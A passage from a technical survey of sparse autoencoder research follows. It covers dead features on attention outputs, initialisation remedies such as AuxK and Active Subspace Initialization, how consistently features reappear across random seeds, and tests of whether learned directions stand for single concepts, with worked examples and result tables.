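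Training also favours common concepts, regardless of initialisation. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 features of widely varying frequency. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

### Why attention outputs produce dead features

Dead features are especially common in SAEs trained on attention outputs, even when residual stream SAEs of the same size have almost none. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the low effective rank of attention outputs. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values' shares of their total. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are about 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. Their entropy is about 0.79, so the effective rank is $e^{0.79}$, or about 2.2 out of a possible 4.

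The number depends on the formula, so results from different measures are not directly comparable. Simon and colleagues apply the same function to variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and would get about 1.2 for this example. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squares by the largest square and gives 1.03. By that measure, the queries, keys and values of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also have low rank in every layer.

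In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs have an effective rank of about 2,520 out of 4,096, in line with the typical 60%. Attention outputs sometimes have a higher effective rank than the residual stream, as in the middle layer of Qwen3-4B (1,122 versus 990) and in Qwen3-8B on computer code.

Wang and colleagues first traced the compression largely to the output matrix $W_O$. In the version published at ICML 2026, they attribute it to overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to. These explanations are compatible because $W_O$ determines where each head can write. The 32 heads in a Llama-3.1-8B layer have 128 dimensions each, so they could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if none of their subspaces overlapped.

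Low rank could cause dead features. For example, suppose activations have two entries but the second is always zero. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ has features in the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. At $(10, 0)$, the encoder gives 10, −10 and 6. The third feature responds to the same signal as the first, but more weakly, so it never ranks highest. It is dead from the start, and training cannot turn it towards the data.

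Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns give the percentage of dead features for different numbers of active features per token.

| Layer and activation | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
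| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attention SAEs always have more dead features, but effective rank cannot fully explain dead features. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet 46% of features are dead at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, both at an L0 of 32. Wang and colleagues describe the relationship as a strong correlation and leave the causal mechanism open. Their SAEs started with both biases at zero, so an off-centre mean may also have contributed.

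### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Older remedies try to revive dead features. Resampling periodically gives them new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple version for a dictionary of 256 features. Every ten passes through the data, it resets any feature active on fewer than 0.5% of examples. That threshold would be too high for a large dictionary, because it would also erase features for rare concepts. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their older types of SAE, which ended up with few dead features.

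Gao and colleagues' own remedy, AuxK, works throughout training:

1. Flag every feature that has not been active for about 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the SAE leaves at the current token, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the flagged features with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and use them to form a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. Add $\frac{1}{32}\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$ to the loss.

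The extra loss term, AuxK, provides a gradient to features that get none from the main loss. It increases compute by about 10%. With AuxK and an encoder initialised as the transpose of the decoder, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4's residual stream.

Simon and colleagues point out that AuxK applies a ReLU before forming $\hat{e}$, so a feature whose encoder value is negative on every token still receives no training signal. In their experiments, AuxK mainly kept more features from dying during training. Conerly and colleagues instead use a small penalty on every feature that is below its activation threshold, which also gives a training signal to features with negative values. They found it extremely helpful but gave no figures.

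The count of dead features also depends on how many tokens researchers sample. A feature that is active on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being inactive throughout a sample of that size. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, some features counted as dead were still active occasionally. A low count shows that the SAE uses its dictionary, but as Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't establish whether the active features correspond to the model's own features.

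### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues' method, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), tries to prevent dead features by choosing starting directions within the part of the space that the activations use most:

1. Record a large set of activation vectors, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $A$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $A = U \Sigma V^T$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, in order of how much the activations vary along them.
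3. Keep the first $d_{init}$ columns as the matrix $V_{active}$.
4. Draw random decoder directions as usual, and project each one onto the space spanned by those columns: $d_i \leftarrow V_{active} V_{active}^T d_i$.
5. Set the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, and train as usual.

For instance, if the activations vary mainly along the first two of three axes, the projection changes a starting direction of $(0.48, 0.64, 0.6)$ to $(0.48, 0.64, 0)$. ASI does not change the loss, and the directions can leave the subspace during training.

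For Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues set $d_{init}$ to 768 of 4,096 dimensions, well below the effective rank, but values from 256 to 2,048 also worked. The documentation for their training software, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, suggests about half of the dimensions and a geometric median for the decoder bias. When Wang and colleagues projected the directions onto random subspaces as a control, the SAEs were worse on every measure, so the benefit comes from using the data's main directions and not just fewer dimensions.

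The next table compares ASI with AuxK and with an ordinary TopK SAE on attention outputs. Each SAE has 32,768 features, 50 of them active per token. The error is normalised, and lower is better.

| Model and layer | Dead: TopK | Dead: AuxK | Dead: ASI | Error: TopK | Error: AuxK | Error: ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
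| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

ASI matches or beats AuxK on error in every row, though sometimes by very little. Compared with ordinary TopK, ASI reduces the error much less than it reduces the number of dead features. In layer 15 of Llama, it revived almost half of the dictionary but reduced the error by only 5%. In layer 7, AuxK left far fewer dead features than ASI but had a higher error, so many of the features it kept alive must have contributed little to the reconstruction.

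The additional live features seem to be about as consistent as the others. In a blind rating of 50 features from each SAE, 31 of the ASI features and 30 of the TopK features had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

### Scaling up with SparseAdam

Wang and colleagues then trained SAEs with between 16,000 and one million features on the attention outputs of Llama's middle layer. ASI had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK and AuxK at every size, but at the largest sizes it left many dead features, more than AuxK did. With one million features, 87% were dead under ordinary TopK, and only combining ASI with a different optimiser, SparseAdam, reduced this to below 1%. This combination also had the lowest error at that size.

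Adam, the standard optimiser, turns gradients into weight changes using two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. The size of each step depends on the first average divided by the square root of the second. While a feature is inactive, both averages shrink towards zero. If the feature then becomes active with gradient $g$, the usual settings restart the first average at $0.1g$ and the second at $0.001g^2$. The ratio is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2, compared with 1 for a steady gradient. This oversized step can make the feature inactive again, perhaps permanently.

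SparseAdam updates a feature's averages and weights only when the feature has a nonzero gradient, so the averages do not go stale between updates. ASI addresses a different cause of dead features, which may explain why the two work well together. The drop from 87% to below 1% therefore does not measure the effect of initialisation alone.

### Where the method helps less

ASI helps little where activations already use most of their dimensions. Wang and colleagues found almost no improvement on the residual stream after layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B.

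ASI hardly helped when training began with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number. This was true with both JumpReLU and TopK, because the directions drifted out of the active subspace during the early phase. ASI therefore does not combine well with the encoder bias that Conerly and colleagues recommend, which makes 10,000 features active at the start. Wang and colleagues suggest training first on data reduced to its main dimensions, then moving to the full space once the SAE is sparse enough.

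ASI can also fail when the rank is extremely low. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, Simon and colleagues found a layer where 4 of 4,096 dimensions held 99% of the variance. ASI prevented dead features there only with a $d_{init}$ of 1 or 2, which puts the whole dictionary on a line or a plane. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction removed all the dead features at the start, but it also changes the loss, so that errors along directions with very little variance count as much as errors along the main ones. None of the attention outputs that Wang and colleagues measured had a rank nearly this low.

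### Starting a replacement attention layer

The same idea works for Lorsa, a sparse replacement for a whole attention layer that uses thousands of very small heads. Each small head reads along one direction of the residual stream and writes along another. Wang and colleagues replaced the 32 heads of a Llama-3.1-8B layer with 32,768 small ones, and started each group of 1,024 from one original head $h$:

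1. Compute the original head's value vectors on a sample of text, and map them back into the residual stream's space with the transpose of $W_V^h$.
2. Subtract the mean and find the main directions of the result, as many as the original head has dimensions.
3. Give each small head a random reading direction $u$ within the space of those directions.
4. Set its writing direction to $W_O^h W_V^h u$, which is what the original head's OV circuit would write after reading $u$.
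5. Scale both directions to length 1, and start the query and key weights from those of the original head.

Step 4 matches what each unit writes to what it reads, like the transposed encoder in an SAE. With this initialisation, Lorsa had far fewer dead heads and a lower reconstruction error than with a random start or AuxK. However, each small head begins as a piece of one original head, so any resemblance between them after training may partly reflect the initialisation and is weak evidence that the model itself divides its computation that way.

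## Whether separate training runs find the same concepts

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. A direction that appears under one seed but not others may be an accident of training. This is a serious possibility because SAEs can reconstruct activations almost as well as usual while staying close to their random starting directions.

Disagreement between runs also wastes work. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers must interpret every new dictionary from scratch unless they can match its features to ones they have already labelled. They want agreement between runs to become a standard measure of SAE quality.

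### Matching features between runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair up the features of two runs. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product if both directions have length 1. Two methods of pairing are common:

- Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B. Several features in run A can have the same partner.
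- Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, gives each feature a different partner and makes the total similarity as large as possible.

For $m$ features with directions $d_i$ in run A and $d'_j$ in run B, the average similarities are

$$\text{nearest neighbour} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j d_i^T d'_j \qquad \text{Hungarian} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{m}\sum_i d_i^T d'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings.

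Suppose run A has the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.96, 0.28)$, while run B has $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both directions in run A are closest to $(1, 0)$ in run B, with similarities of 1 and 0.96, so the nearest-neighbour average is 0.98. Hungarian matching has to pair one of them with $(0, 1)$, and the best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.28, for an average of 0.64. The nearest-neighbour average is high even though no direction in run A is close to $(0, 1)$.

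The choice between the two methods matters less for real dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the sets of matched features they gave overlapped by about 98%. Many papers report a distance, which is 1 minus the average similarity.

A similarity of 0.7, a common threshold for a match, is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.15.

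### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features.

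Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10. A single run therefore probably misses some interpretable features.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and measured an average Hungarian similarity of about 0.80, ignoring the sign of each cosine. This average is partly compatible with the 42%, because many features can still fall below the 0.7 threshold. For example, if half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half the features would pass. The studies also used different activations and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and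 Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

Nobody has settled whether TopK makes SAEs more or less consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found them more consistent. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most agreement for each type of SAE, so their figures show what is attainable rather than typical. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, mention another, which is that the SAEs had different shares of dead features. A feature that dies early stays near its random starting direction, so it rarely matches a feature from another run.

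Agreement is much higher for common features. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, to 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the two features' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs below 0.12.

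Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7 and calculated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

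As a group, the unstable directions occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and it was largely the same part in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often find the same region but divide it along different axes.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B. Training on 5 million tokens gave reconstruction close to that of the full run, but only 2% of the resulting features had a strict match in the full run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

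### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries more reproducible by restricting where their directions can point:

1. Divide the activation vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and stack the cluster averages, or centroids, as the rows of a matrix $C$.
2. Make every dictionary direction a weighted average of centroids, $D = WC$. The weights in each row of $W$ are at least zero and add up to 1.
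3. Train $W$ and keep $C$ fixed.

If the centroids are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the direction $(0.7, 0.3)$. No choice of weights gives $(-1, 0)$, which an ordinary SAE could learn. A relaxed version allows a small correction to move each direction outside this range.

On the vision model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues reported an average similarity between runs of 0.927 for the relaxed version, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both captured about 89% of the variation in the activations. All of their experiments used vision models.

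### Agreement without convergence

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the agreement is high because every run starts from the same dictionary. In Fel and colleagues' method, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so each feature starts as one of the centroids, and every run uses the same centroids. A small distance between the dictionaries after training therefore shows only that training did not move them far apart.

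Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence from different starting points. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result. To test for it, they started the archetypal runs from different random weights and tracked the nearest-neighbour distance between dictionaries on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. The distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts it fell to about 0.17. In this test, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

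They also separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared starting point. The next table gives the Hungarian distance between two runs (lower is better) and the share of variation captured on Pythia-160M.

| SAE | Start | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variation captured, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal | shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.170 | 76% |
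| Ordinary TopK | shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91% |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start had a smaller distance between runs than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations better. The agreement between runs evidently did not require the archetypal constraint.

These tests covered one layer of one language model and images of a single class, rabbits, without a search for better settings. They also do not refute Fel and colleagues' other results. In one experiment, an SAE had to give each object in a set of collages its own feature, and the relaxed archetypal SAE reached 94–96% accuracy, compared with 81–83% for TopK. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

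Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. Similar features in two of these SAEs are therefore weaker evidence that separate runs find the same concepts than they would be with independent starts. Initialising every run from the same data samples would cause the same problem.

### Cosine similarity on uncentred data

Brzozowski and Chung also criticize the use of cosine similarity. It compares angles as seen from the origin, so it can make quite different vectors look alike if they are all far from the origin in the same direction. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which point in opposite directions.

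The k-means centroids had an average similarity to one another of 0.36 on Pythia-160M and 0.30 on DINOv2, and centring the data reduced both to about zero. A method that keeps its directions near the centroids of uncentred data can therefore score well on stability without finding the same features in each run. Fel and colleagues say that they standardised their data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public code. Brzozowski and Chung centred the data in their own experiments, so this distortion does not explain their results.

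### Why different dictionaries can fit equally well

Separate training runs can learn different dictionaries because many dictionaries may have the same loss. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this can happen even if every concept is a direction. They analyse a simplified loss for data so sparse that concepts appear one at a time.

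One of their examples has two equally common concepts, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a dictionary of two features, one of which is dead. The live feature responds to both concepts with strength 1 and has the decoder direction $(0.5, 0.5)$. The squared error is 0.5 for each concept, or 1 in total. The gradient is zero, so training can stop at this spurious minimum, although a dictionary with one feature per concept would have no error.

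A live feature that reconstructs $(1, 0)$ perfectly and ignores $(0, 1)$ has a total error of 1, the same as this mixture, and so do suitably scaled features in every direction between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Different seeds could therefore lead to different directions with the same loss. Reviving the dead feature could avoid this. Tang and colleagues found that resampling dead features lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

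A dictionary can also reconstruct everything perfectly without containing any of the true directions. For the same two concepts, consider the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, with an encoder equal to the transposed decoder and a ReLU. The concept $(1, 0)$ activates the first two directions at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, and their weighted sum is exactly $(1, 0)$. The concept $(0, 1)$ activates the first and third at strengths 0.8 and 0.6, and their weighted sum is exactly $(0, 1)$.

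Song and colleagues use a uniqueness theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can learn the same features in separate training runs. The theorem assumes that every activation is a combination of at most $k$ directions, that no two different combinations of that size give the same vector, and that the data are varied enough. Under these conditions, all dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active features are the same, apart from the order and scaling of their features. On artificial data with a known $k$, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

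Real SAEs do not meet these conditions. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model, and reconstructions always leave some error. A theorem about perfect solutions also does not guarantee that training finds one.

Giving an SAE too many features also makes separate runs disagree. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for 80 true directions, it recovered those directions with a similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between separate runs was only 0.77. A feature that does not reappear in another run is therefore not necessarily wrong.

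Tang and colleagues propose to reduce the ambiguity by pulling some features towards directions already known to be meaningful. On artificial data, a TopK SAE trained this way recovered 87.6% of the other true features, up from 84.9%. The method requires knowing some concepts in advance, and agreement between runs on the features it pulls towards known directions would not be evidence of convergence.

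### Aligning the encoder and decoder

Three methods published in 2026 are meant to improve agreement between training runs by changing how SAEs assign strengths to features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) introduced the simplest in *Aligned Training*. They found that in ordinary SAEs, the dot product of a feature's encoder direction $r_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ was close to 1 for many features but near zero for a substantial share. Features with low dot products were less likely to reappear in another dictionary.

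Their method fixes the dot product at 1. Training adjusts a free vector $u_i$, and the encoder direction is

$$r_i = u_i + \frac{1 - u_i^T d_i}{\|d_i\|^2} d_i$$

For $d_i = (1, 0)$ and $u_i = (0.4, 0.5)$, this gives $r_i = (1, 0.5)$. The encoder can still vary in directions perpendicular to $d_i$, so it has more freedom than an encoder that must equal the transposed decoder throughout training.

In ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, the share of dead features fell from about 20% to nearly zero, and reconstruction improved. Aligned SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B also agreed more across seeds throughout training, but Brzozowski and Chung report this gain only as curves.

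### Solving for the strengths directly

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. They suspect that its single step estimates feature strengths poorly, and that these errors then send the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Their method, ConSDL, repeats four steps:

1. For each activation vector, search for the non-negative strengths that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, using the present dictionary.
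2. Keep the features that are active and recalculate their strengths without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. Hold the strengths fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. In the same adjustment, push apart very similar directions that are active together.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and two vision models. Between runs, dictionary directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and the strengths of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six other types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best alternative on each measure. The main benefit is therefore more consistent feature strengths.

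High similarity between dictionaries can be misleading. When Choi and colleagues left out the fourth step on Pythia-160M, similarity rose from 0.81 to 0.84, but 3,191 of the 12,288 features were duplicates, compared with none when the step was included. ConSDL takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and they did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

### Identifiable SAEs

Two runs can learn the same directions and still represent the same token's vector differently. With the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ equals 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and it also equals the first plus the third. Both sums are exact and use two directions.

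Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a fixed dictionary can leave this kind of ambiguity. They call a model identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. To bring a TopK SAE closer to identifiability, they allowed negative strengths, penalised overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times.

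The table gives their results on Pythia-160M, with each row adding one change. Overlap is the number of matched features active in both runs at a token, divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With the overlap penalty | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
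| With the five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The similarity for ordinary TopK is close to Song and colleagues' 0.80, but fewer than half of the active features coincide. Negative strengths account for all of the improvement on this model, and the other two changes reduce agreement. The five-step encoder has the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement between runs, although it made runs almost identical on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck on real activations.

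### Applying the results to attention

None of these experiments measured agreement between dictionaries trained on attention outputs. Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues used the residual stream, as did Brzozowski and Chung for language models. Paulo and Belrose used mainly MLPs, with some comparisons on the residual stream. Choi and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues name only the layer for their language models, which usually means the residual stream. The DINOv2 experiments concern images.

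Results for attention could well be worse. Attention outputs have a low effective rank and produce many dead features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were concentrated in lower-dimensional regions, and they suggest that compression in attention outputs may be one source of such regions. Researchers could easily test this by training several SAEs on the same attention layer from independent initializations and reporting the distance between them before and after training.

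Even if every run finds the same direction, the model may not use it. Every run fits the same activations, so every run can pick up a pattern that later layers do not use. In $z_{cat}$, for example, a direction could reappear under every seed even though the output matrix shrinks it almost to nothing. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and separately testing a feature's causal role. The causal tests check whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept.

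## Testing whether a learned direction stands for one concept

Researchers who call a feature a concept direction may be making any of three claims:

- People can read it, meaning that they can see a pattern in the texts that activate it.
- It marks one concept, meaning that it is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise.
- The model computes with it, meaning that the direction is one of the parts from which the model builds its predictions.

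A feature that is active on half of all mentions of dogs, and on nothing else, is easy to interpret but does not reliably detect the concept. A feature can also detect a concept perfectly without affecting what the model predicts. The shares of interpretable features given earlier measure only how many features people can interpret.

In this section, only the tests on the "board" feature and two similar ones used an attention dictionary. The others used the residual stream or MLPs.

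### Specificity and sensitivity

A test of whether a feature marks one concept has two halves. Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. With $TP$ for correct activations, $FP$ for activations without the concept and $FN$ for missed cases,

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

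Statisticians usually call these ratios precision and recall. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is low if either is low. Suppose a text mentions dogs at 100 tokens, and a feature is active at 50 of them and nowhere else. Its specificity is 1, its sensitivity is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67.

Both ratios require a way to tell whether the concept is present without looking at the feature. For a simple concept, a short program, called a proxy, can do this.

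### The "board" feature

Kissane and colleagues tested the feature in GELU-2L that seems to stand for "'board' should come next by induction". As a proxy for this concept, they looked for tokens that had been followed by "board" earlier in the text, such as a second "black" after "blackboard".

Strong activations of the feature almost always matched the proxy, but many weak ones did not. The researchers suggest three causes. Some false positives were looser cases of "board" induction that the proxy missed. The dictionary may also be too small, with fewer features than the vocabulary has tokens, so the SAE builds missing features from weak activations of others. Superposition would also produce some interference in any case. The weak activations matter less than the strong ones because most of the feature's total activation came from true cases.

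To test sensitivity, they searched a million tokens and found 68 places where the proxy matched but the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because another token was a stronger candidate for induction. In one, a program listing contained "onBoardUpdate" followed by other names beginning with "on", such as "onChallengeAdd". The misses suggest that the feature tracks the prediction of "board" rather than the literal pattern. However, excusing misses after reading them makes the test less strict, and sensitivity can't be calculated from the 68 misses without the total number of proxy matches.

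Kissane and colleagues also tried to refute their label:

- The feature might respond to induction for any token. In repeated random text, it was active only where "board" was due.
- It might respond whenever the model expects "board". It was inactive after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board", but became active when "chalkboard" appeared earlier in the sentence.

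Removing the feature wherever it was active in 10 million tokens made the model's predictions worse, and 82% of the added loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. This is evidence that the model uses the direction and that the label is accurate.

The same researchers checked a feature for questions starting with "Which" and one for texts about pets, using cruder proxies. The first proxy marked up to ten tokens after "Which", stopping at any punctuation, and the second marked every token after a word from a list of pet terms. Again, strong activations were specific to the concept, while weak ones also appeared on other text.

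### Automated interpretability scores

Researchers cannot write a proxy for every feature in a large dictionary, so they often have language models do the testing:

1. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description.
2. A language model receives the description and new texts, some of which activate the feature.
3. It predicts which texts activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy.

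In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the test uses 10 active and 10 inactive examples per neuron, so random guessing would score 0.5. Neurons averaged 0.866 in a transformer designed to have few neurons active at once, and 0.605 in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the test. In detection, the language model picks out the texts that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it is given texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the activating ones. In simulation, it predicts the strength of the activation at each token, which takes more compute.

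A description can score highly even when the feature has poor sensitivity to the concept described. Suppose a feature is active only on basketball and its description is "sport". The active examples all fit the description, and randomly chosen inactive examples seldom mention any sport, so the score is nearly perfect. Inactive examples about tennis, football or swimming would expose the error.

Scores also depend on which activations the test includes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scores were much lower on random fragments of text than on a mixture that included the strongest activations. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

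### Separating concepts by activation strength

A feature that is active for several concepts may respond to each with a different strength. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, designed a score to measure this. Let $p_i$ be the distribution of a feature's activations on texts with concept $i$, let $m$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. The score is the normalised Jensen–Shannon distance

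$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(m) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a feature is strongly active on 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, and weakly active on the rest. The average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1 bit, and each distribution alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so $D \approx \sqrt{1 - 0.47} \approx 0.73$.

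Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, using public SAEs and five labelled datasets. The table gives the averages for Gemma's neurons and for two SAEs with about 100 active features per token.

| Dataset | Classes | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
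| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features separate the classes better on every dataset, but a feature can separate classes without having a single meaning. A feature with strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four news topics would score 1, although it responds to all of them. A feature also scores 1 if all its activations come from one class, which could favour features that are rarely active.

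The researchers then suppressed one class at a time. Full masking sets the most relevant features to zero. Their own partial method, APP, multiplies each activation by 1 minus the probability that an activation of that strength comes from the target class. If this probability is 80%, a fifth of the activation remains. They measured selectivity as the loss of accuracy on the target class minus the average loss on the others, and side effects as the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. These are the results for news topics in Gemma:

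| Units changed | Method | Selectivity | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | full masking | 0.096 | 16.9 |
| Neurons | APP | 0.347 | 0.39 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | full masking | 0.602 | 4.76 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | APP | 0.601 | 0.23 |

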